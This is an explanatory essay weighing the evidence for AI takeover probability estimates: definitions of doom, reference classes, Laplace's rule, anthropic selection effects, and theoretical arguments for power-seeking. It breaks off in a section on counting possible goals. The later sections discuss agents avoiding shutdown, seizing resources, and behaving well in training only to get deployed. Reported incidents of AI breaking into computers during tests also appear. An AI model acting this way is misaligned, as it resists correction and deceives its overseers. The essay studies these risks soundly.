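# How reliable is the evidence about the probability of AI takeover?

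## What is being estimated and what would make an estimate reliable

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Researchers, company executives and forecasters have estimated its probability, and the related probability that AI causes human extinction, at anywhere from almost zero to almost one. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term to an inside joke of the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI. People often give a p(doom) without saying which outcome they mean or by what date.

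These figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), agreed and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come within a few years. Axios printed all three posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and called the warnings impossible to validate or appraise, but also called it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. Hubinger's figure concerns future systems. He considers the current risk low, according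 to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

Critics questioned the basis for the warnings in different ways. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had produced no documents and no specific cases of companies ignoring danger. Such evidence would bear on how the companies behave, but it would not settle whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's number "a hunch with a percent sign". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, disputed the scenario behind the number. He doubted that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in nearly every field.

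Some people who give such numbers concede much of this. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but the public hears it as a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. An engineer could derive an aircraft's failure rate from tests and past flights, but Hubinger has no comparable evidence to use.

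### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

Part of the spread in published figures comes from people answering different questions. "Doom" covers at least four outcomes:

- An AI takeover concerns who holds control. AI systems could seize it and leave everyone alive.
- Human extinction concerns survival, and AI could contribute to it without any takeover, for instance if terrorists used a model to design a pathogen.
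- Permanent disempowerment means that people lose for good the ability to decide their own future. An irreversible takeover would bring it about. So, for nearly everyone, would a human dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow.
- A mass-death catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but may leave survivors who rebuild. The share varies: some forecasts ask about a tenth of the world's population and others about more than half.

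The broader term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any similarly grave, permanent loss of humanity's control or prospects. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction alone, while Scribner notes that others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean any of these outcomes.

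A probability of AI takeover is close to uninterpretable without a deadline. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance within ten years would amount to about 1% a year, which would add up to about 54% by 2100. The real risk is unlikely to be so even, but the example shows how much the deadline matters. Deadlines can also change when estimates are repeated. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restates his figure as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, which puts the same risk into less than half the time.

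Some estimates are conditional. A probability of takeover "if someone builds superintelligence" leaves out the chance that nobody does. The unconditional probability is the conditional figure multiplied by the probability that the condition holds, plus the probability that takeover happens without it. Suppose two people both give a 40% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives this century and zero otherwise. If one thinks its arrival is 90% likely and the other 20%, their unconditional estimates will be 36% and 8%. Someone who hears only those two figures could conclude that they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, when they disagree only about how likely it is to arrive.

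Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, showed in a 2023 post how much one person's answers can differ. The figures below are his estimates at the time, broken down as in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Figure (2023) | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% later on, by smarter systems that those AI systems build |
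| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% additional extinction; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

Christiano could have given his p(doom) that year as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on how doom was defined, without changing his mind. The ten-year windows also start when powerful AI arrives, so estimating the probability by a calendar date requires a separate forecast of when that will happen.

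Even careful categories like these have gaps. The 9% appears once as the chance that most humans die and once as a chance of extinction. Christiano explained under the post that he thought the two were about equal. One reader of the graphical version objected that a dictator who ruled for a thousand years and then fell would fit neither a good future nor an irreversibly ruined one. Christiano's numbers also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. He wrote in the same discussion that his 15% for takeover by human-built systems would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort, though he thought it hard to say exactly what "no effort" would mean.

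The change in Christiano's estimates is easy to misread. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His 2023 figure for takeover by human-built AI was also 15%, but it had no calendar deadline. If the two outcomes are roughly the same, his overall estimate has gone up, unless he thinks almost all of the danger will have passed by late 2029.

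### Degrees of belief and measured frequencies

All the figures above are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something. They differ from measured frequencies, which are calculated from records. Cosmos Institute gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo the calculation, and a bad error would show up in the next year's deaths. Nobody has such records for AI takeover, so Hubinger's "more than 10%" describes his own belief, given what he knows.

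Subjective probabilities do have to be consistent with each other. Christiano gives 15% and 7% to two mutually exclusive kinds of takeover, so he must give 22% to takeover overall. A bookmaker could sell anyone who broke this rule a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. But a person who estimates 5% and a person who estimates 95% can both be consistent, so the rules of probability give no reason to prefer either estimate.

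A single outcome can't show that a 30% estimate was wrong, whether the estimate is for AI takeover or for rain tomorrow. Weather forecasters can demonstrate skill because they issue hundreds of forecasts, and it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance. This match between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration, and Cosmos Institute's essay accepts it as a reason to trust good forecasters on ordinary questions. The essay concludes that a p(doom) tells us nothing about the world, because someone who says 30% can claim to be consistent with both survival and catastrophe. The same reasoning would dismiss any single rain forecast. Takeover estimates differ from rain forecasts in that there aren't hundreds of comparable cases to check them against, but this lack of evidence is not an objection to putting numbers on beliefs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan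 and Sayash Kapoor, two of the sharpest critics of p(doom) figures, largely agree in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they understand the situation too poorly to do so. Those who treat probability as a degree of belief, often called Bayesians, reply that people can always state how strongly they believe something, so any situation can be given a probability. That seems right, but the number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who gives 10% to a particular face of a fair ten-sided die and someone who gives 10% to AI takeover have stated the same probability. But further information would hardly change the first figure,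 while it might triple the second or cut it to almost nothing.

### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

A forecaster may be satisfied with an estimate that does not persuade anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to try to persuade others.

Most risk estimates rest on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used for the estimate, and the frequency of accidents among them is the base rate. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgment. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Cosmos Institute cites, argued that this problem affects subjective probabilities too. For example, a person who classes AI extinction as "new technology going wrong" will start from a different figure than one who classes it as "species-level catastrophe".

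A trusted theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. No one has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much less frequent impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Using physics and data from nuclear weapons tests, they can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and make world agriculture collapse. The method works because the system is purely physical.

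A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory to draw on can offer only judgment, and is asking sceptics to trust the forecaster instead of an argument. Forecasters usually justify that trust by pointing to their record of good predictions on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of the three works for extinction by AI, because no past event resembles it closely enough, no theory of technology and government is firm enough to calculate from, and success in forecasting other questions does not show skill at this one. They therefore reject using such estimates in public policy, where a government must justify burdensome restrictions to people who doubt the danger. They do not object to the forecasting as an academic activity.

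### Five tests of an estimate

Estimates can all fall short of that demanding standard and still differ a good deal in quality. Five questions help to compare their quality: whether an estimate has stated grounds, whether it stays about the same when someone rewords the question, whether informed people agree on it, whether it comes from people with a relevant record, and whether it changes with new evidence.

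Hubinger's post did give some grounds, saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. This is a reason for worry, but it doesn't explain why the probability should be 10% rather than 3% or 40%. A frequency from comparable cases would better support a specific number, as would a chain of steps with a probability for each, because readers could then dispute the parts.

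An estimate is steady if it changes little when the question is reworded or the same person is asked again. Christiano warned in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence, and he told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. A change of method can also shift an estimate. The estimate in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a 2026 post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, had risen since the previous year, mostly because the writer changed how he combined his judgments. He had decided that the old method understated the risk by more than a factor of ten, and giving the new figure to two decimal places doesn't indicate how much it might change again.

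Experts disagree widely. Scribner lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's probability of doom as 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Cosmos Institute compares this kind of spread to cardiologists looking at the same scans and putting the chance of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is a little unfair, since AI researchers are often answering different questions, but different definitions can't reconcile Yampolskiy's view with LeCun's. Agreement alone would not make the estimates reliable either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people may enter AI research because they already believe AI can change the world, and averaging their answers would preserve any error they share.

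A relevant track record is harder to find. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the remedy for vague forecasts found by Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on forecasting, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is no use when the forecast is about the death of all humans, but we can ask how similar a forecaster's past successes are to the present question. Someone who has correctly predicted what AI systems would be able to do deserves more attention than someone who has correctly predicted elections, though forecasting what AI can do is still quite different from forecasting whether it will take over.

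An estimate is more reliable if new evidence can correct it. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had put the death rate among people infected with Covid at 10% instead of 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the mistake. Experiments on whether models deceive their users, incidents, and the pace of AI progress can also correct estimates of AI takeover, but more weakly and less directly. Christiano's 2026 statement cites such evidence: the recent growth in capabilities, the continued difficulty of alignment, and incidents which suggest to him that training AI agents to earn as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control. The test is stricter when people say beforehand which findings would raise or lower their estimate, because afterwards they can read almost any news about AI as confirming what they already feared or hoped.

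## Evidence from past events

A base rate is easiest to turn into a risk estimate when the rare disaster is a larger version of a common event, as with asteroid impacts. Scientists estimate how often smaller impacts of different energies happen each year, fit a curve to those rates, and extend it to larger impacts. Suppose that impacts above some modest energy happen once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them one-eighth as frequent. After six tenfold increases, impacts a million times as energetic should happen about once in 260,000 years. The estimate assumes that the curve holds far beyond the observed impacts, but researchers can check this against old craters and telescope surveys.

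The same procedure is much less reliable when people cause the harm. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applied it to a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls followed a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a fixed factor. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal warns against taking this number very seriously. The data span about three orders of magnitude and the extension adds seven more, so a very slight downward bend in the curve could cut the probability a thousandfold. The exponent that sets the curve's steepness also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Estimates based on war deaths are similarly sensitive to the choice of curve. In *Can a conflict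 cause human extinction?*, some curves gave a probability of extinction of 5% or more, which the writer thought far too high, while curves fitted only to the deadliest years made extinction astronomically unlikely.

Past AI incidents don't form a curve that we could extend to estimate the probability of takeover. AI systems have broken into companies' computers during safety tests, but nobody knows where such an incident belongs on a scale that ends in control over humanity, or how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more serious. AI systems, unlike asteroids, also become more capable from year to year. titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

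Human behaviour is also harder to separate from the risk of AI takeover than from the risk of an asteroid impact. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids head for Earth without knowing whether people would manage to deflect one. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that AI has no such natural baseline. AI would not exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of developing a product.

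### The proposed reference classes

People who want a base rate for AI takeover have therefore turned to looser comparisons, such as species that lost out to a more capable one. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on what humans decide. These cases suggest that a less capable species can lose control of its future even if nobody sets out to harm it. But AI developers design their systems, test them before release and choose which ones to keep, and Neanderthals had no such control over modern humans. It is also unclear how to calculate a frequency from such cases, because rats and crows do well alongside humans, and researchers still argue over how much climate and interbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

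Conquests resemble AI takeover in one respect, because they are deliberate seizures of power. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men, so a small group with better weapons and tactics can sometimes overcome a vast state. Pizarro also benefited from a recent Inca civil war, from epidemics and, later, from local allies. Well-known conquests are a biased sample, because people remember the successes. A base rate would need to include failures, such as Italy's defeat by Ethiopia at Adwa in 1896. The comparison is also limited because Pizarro arrived with his own ambitions, whereas people disagree about whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with those of their developers.

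The industrial revolution is a more reassuring precedent. Machines took over much of the work that people and animals had done, incomes eventually rose many times over, and humans stayed in charge. However, this is a single case, and a steam engine could not make plans or resist being switched off. It is also unclear whether humans in a world of advanced AI would be in the position of the people in this case or of the horses and mules. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply.

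Technological disasters have happened often enough, at least in mature industries, for researchers to estimate how frequent they are. They show that competent developers can badly misjudge a new technology. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million. They also show that known safety measures can lapse, as at the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. These disasters are useful evidence that AI developers will make mistakes, but poor evidence about whether a mistake would be permanent. After a gas leak, the gas disperses and investigators can make the next plant safer, whereas an AI system that had taken control might prevent people from correcting the error.

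Sceptics often point to failed predictions of doom. The followers of the preacher William Miller expected the world to end in 1844, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but this would be true however good the predictors were, since nobody would be left to record a success. Some predictions of smaller catastrophes have come true. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, note that microbiology textbooks contained warnings of a catastrophe like the Covid-19 pandemic 20 years before it happened. The failed prophecies are a good reason to ask for more than a confident warning, but they provide very little evidence about AI itself.

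### Can broader classes rescue the method?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such comparisons as a source of numbers. They treat similarity to past cases as a spectrum, with coin tosses at one end. Car accidents come next, where the choice of past data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, followed by geopolitical events, where the choice is much less clear. They put extinction by AI far beyond those. They consider the central unknowns to be whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and they argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no information about these questions. They accept, however, that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative insights.

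Tetlock has defended using reference classes for events that look unique. No country had left the eurozone as of 2015, so a Greek exit seemed to have no precedent. Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, answered that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a country withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. All of these have happened many times. A guide to his methods, Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, advises forecasters to ask how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a forecasting project in which volunteers were trained to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case.

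Tetlock and colleagues' team won a series of tournaments run by the US intelligence community. This gives the approach practical support, although the training was only one of several things that set the team apart. The tournaments also used questions about events that the question-writers judged to be between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of such methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows how quickly.

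Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI resembles a more capable species, and that such cases end in a loss of control half the time. Otherwise, the forecaster treats AI as an ordinary new technology with a 0.1% chance of takeover. The combined estimate is about 5%. If the forecaster gives the species comparison a weight of 1% instead, the estimate falls to 0.6%. The estimate depends mainly on that weight, which no historical record can supply. Tetlock is right that broader classes always exist, and considering several of them can stop a forecaster from relying on a favourite analogy. But the Greek classes contained roughly comparable events with known outcomes, whereas the classes for AI imply probabilities from almost zero to near certainty.

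Narayanan and Kapoor go too far, though, if they mean that the comparisons are irrelevant to the probability of AI takeover. Comparisons with other species and with conquests are some evidence about what could happen if AI systems with conflicting aims became much more capable than people. Industrial accidents are some evidence about how carefully companies would develop AI. Neither shows how likely AI systems are to become that capable or to have such aims.

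### Counting the years without a takeover

Another approach is to use AI's own history, in which no takeover has happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for such cases. It assumes that an event has the same unknown chance in every trial and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first trial. Each trial without the event makes the high values less plausible. After n trials without the event, the estimated chance for the next trial is 1/(n+2), which is the average of the possible values weighted by how plausible they now are.

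AI has been a research field for about 70 years without a takeover. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance of takeover in the next year, or roughly 1.4%. If each released model is a trial and developers have released 1,000 of them, the rule gives a 1/1,002 chance for the next model, or roughly 0.1%. If developers release another 100 models in the coming year, the chance that at least one of them takes over is about 9%. Two reasonable ways of counting the same history therefore give estimates for the same year that differ more than sixfold.

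The estimate also depends on when the count starts. Starting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, on the grounds that earlier programs were too different, leaves only four years without a takeover and gives an estimate of 1/6, or about 17%. Laplace's starting assumption is also open to question, since it implies a 50% chance of takeover in the first year of AI research. A common alternative, which initially gives more weight to chances close to 0 and 1, halves the 70-year figure to about 0.7%.

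The larger problem is that the trials are not alike. A draughts program from the 1950s could not have taken over the world, so its failure to do so provides no reassurance about a system that could. The relevant trials would be systems able to take over, and as far as anyone knows there have been none. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption.

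### Would a dangerous past leave a record?

A record without disasters is also hard to interpret when the disaster would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on observed frequencies will systematically underestimate such risks. The "shadow" is the set of histories that left nobody to look back on them.

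Their main example is a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period. Humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 100 planets in this situation. After one period, 50 have had no eruption, 45 have lost their inhabitants, and 5 have had an eruption that the inhabitants survived. Of the 55 planets that are still inhabited, only 5, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their geological record. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already applied similar reasoning to the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have led to humans, so humans were bound to find one of that size in their past.

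In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that if intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival cannot rule out with 99% confidence that cosmic disasters typically sterilise a region of space every 1,000 years. Their *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* therefore uses the times at which habitable planets form, instead of Earth's survival, to set a limit on how frequent such disasters could be. If they were very frequent, observers should expect to live on a planet that formed early.

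In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this worry is mistaken. According to Thomas, the volcano calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will see, but a geologist has to estimate the chance from the record. Survivors would tend to see fewer eruptions than the true chance implies, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But a world with frequent deadly eruptions would probably have lost its inhabitants long ago, so survival is a reason to lower it. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

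For example, suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption. Life would survive that long about 39% of the time if the chance of an eruption in each period were one in eleven, but only about 0.14% of the time if it were one half. Survival therefore favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Among worlds where life survives, a single eruption is about four times as likely with the higher chance. Together, survival and the single eruption favour the lower chance by about 70 to 1, exactly the ratio that one head in eleven coin flips would give.

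Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. Unlike a human geologist, the Martian could have seen humanity die out, but both know the same facts about Earth and should draw the same conclusion. Thomas expects disagreement about the premise that people should keep using ordinary chances even when an outcome affects how many observers will ever exist. This premise is false under some theories of how to reason from one's own existence. For anyone who accepts it, the argument seems convincing, and the geological record is as good a guide to deadly eruptions as to harmless ones.

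That conclusion helps with natural hazards much more than with AI. On Thomas's analysis, humanity's survival for roughly 200,000 years favours a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Those years included asteroids and volcanoes but, until very recently, no AI. The selection problem is also narrower for takeover than for extinction, because people could survive a takeover and observe it. Nobody has observed such a takeover, and selection effects don't distort that part of the record, but it covers only AI systems that were probably too weak to succeed.

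## Theoretical arguments that capable AI would seek power

History offers few precedents for an AI takeover, so much of the case for expecting one rests on the theory that a capable agent would have reason to seek power almost regardless of its goals. Seeking power here means acting to gain resources, influence or freedom from control as a means to some further aim.

### Instrumental convergence

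The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom's name for it is instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final aims converge on the same instrumental aims, which they pursue for the sake of something else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will build AI agents, meaning systems that make plans and choose actions to advance some aim.
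2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final aim. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. An agent will achieve most final aims more fully if it survives, keeps its aims unchanged, becomes smarter, develops better technology and acquires resources.
4. A capable agent will therefore pursue these things, whatever its final aim.
5. Humans can switch the agent off and they use resources that it needs, so an agent that is able to take control from them will do so.

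Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would help it, so it would have reason to turn all the matter it could get into more of them, including the matter in humans, who might also interfere. In 2014 Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe looks like the default outcome of building superintelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged this conclusion and never set out a careful argument for it.

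Gallow also asks why a system that can play chess or direct air traffic must want anything at all, since most technology works without wanting. Tarsney (2025) answers in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that companies will choose to build agents, because a system that carries out plans by itself can replace human labour. The claim about useful means is also fairly secure, at least for agents that always want more of something. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but each still has a reason to want control of everything, which puts them in conflict.

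The argument is weaker when it moves from the claim that power would be useful to an AI to the claim that the AI would pursue it. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with most aims, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money helps with most human aims too, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Gallow argues that being a billionaire would be useful to most of us, but few of us try to become one because it would take years and probably fail. An AI whose only aim was to fetch a quart of milk quickly would be slowed down by hoarding resources.

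Defenders reply that an AI would have no scruples unless developers managed to instil them, and that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. The point about scruples seems right. The point about drawbacks is less clear, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and the argument starts from the premise that nobody knows what the agent wants. In *Philosophical Studies*, philosophers have also questioned other parts of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

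### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of the argument mathematically. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal agent takes the route that collects the most reward over time. The power of a state is roughly how much reward an optimal agent could collect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions, so a powerful state is a good starting point for many different goals.

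Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places, A or B. The agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, and the rewards for shutdown, A and B are random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then worth 1/2 on average. In the room, the agent can choose the better of A and B, which is worth 2/3 on average, so the room gives it more power.

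We can also ask how often the room is the better choice. Take the rewards 1, 2 and 3 and assign them to the three states in every possible order:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

The room is the better choice in four of the six cases, whichever three different numbers are used. If the room had 99 places instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100.

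Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, and the futures available under one include a relabelled copy of all the futures available under the other. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among states favour the option with more futures as favour the other option. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, it follows that most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

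The theorem counters the common objection that fears of power-seeking merely project human instincts onto machines. The agent in the example has no survival instinct and avoids shutdown only because its favourite state is usually something other than being shut down.

However, power in this sense is different from power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else. An agent can also do best by passing up power. Suppose an agent can go to a hub that leads to three destinations or take a short cut that leads to only two of them. The hub has a power of 3/4, and the end of the short cut has a power of 2/3. But if the agent cares even slightly about arriving early, it will go to the hub only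 when the destination the short cut doesn't reach is the best, which happens a third of the time. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a graph with the same values.

In a more playful objection, Thorstad imagines that developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep in different ways. Dreamland offers more futures than the room does, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is sound, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do. The proof still holds, but the objection shows how much the result depends on how the modeller divides the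 world into states.

### Random goals and trained systems

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would choose. In Turner and colleagues' model, rewards depend only on the states the agent visits. Gallow lets the agent care about everything, including how it gets its results, so an agent that wants to calculate pi might strongly prefer not to interrupt that work to conquer the world. In any single decision between two options, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options some biases appear, but they can be mild, as in one illustration where the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

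Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the prediction of catastrophe.

This may understate the case for convergence. Suppose an agent has 100 possible plans, and 90 of them begin with getting money. Even if each plan is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a 90% chance of starting by getting money. Gallow's bias towards having more choices later already allows for something like this. The strength of the effect in a real decision depends on what the plans are and on how we spread probability over the agent's possible desires. When readers of a draft objected to drawing desires at random, Gallow asked them which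 distribution they would use instead.

Tarsney partly defends convergence. An agent surely has more power if it can do everything it could do before and more besides, and agents with random goals do tend to prefer having more power in this sense. But many real options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the others would prefer the first power, because it could then be certain of avoiding the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome would prefer the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. So we can't predict which power an agent would seek without knowing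 something about its goals.

The difficulty shrinks if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything would help it achieve nearly any goal. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to better predict the behavior of an AI that could plausibly take over than of one with many rivals of similar strength. Even an AI that could take over might not try if its prospects were already good or the attempt had serious downsides. On this view, the probability of takeover depends on how large a lead one system could gain over everyone else.

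The bigger problem is that developers do not choose goals at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If the values Thorstad assigns to the two outcomes were swapped, robbery would be the better choice, and adding blackmail and murder as options makes the values that favour crime far more numerous. This does not make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime, because a person's upbringing does not assign values at random, and the same is true of AI training. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that "most" in their theorem refers only to the number of reward functions, and that some may be more likely than others in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard.

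Later theorems have relaxed some of the assumptions. Turner extended the results to many agents that do not act optimally, provided that changing their goals would redirect their behaviour. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that a trained agent ends up with some goal that fits its training rewards, and proved that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to real AI development, but the proof still relies on counting goals, now only those that fit the training rewards, so it does not show how strongly real training favours some of these goals over others.

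Thorstad also thinks that language models understand human morality too well to pursue a goal as crudely as the theory suggests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on moral grounds. Its response is good evidence that it understood why the plan was wrong, but weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because a system with dangerous aims could give the same answer. Laboratory tests of how models act when they have a chance to gain power provide more direct evidence about that.

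### Counting possible goals

The same difficulty affects a broader family of arguments that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have aims their developers did not intend. A system that aims to help people will behave well in training, but so might a system with almost any other aim, if it understands that good behaviour will get it deployed. There are few helpful aims and a vast number of others, so, according to this counting argument, a well-behaved system probably has one of the others.

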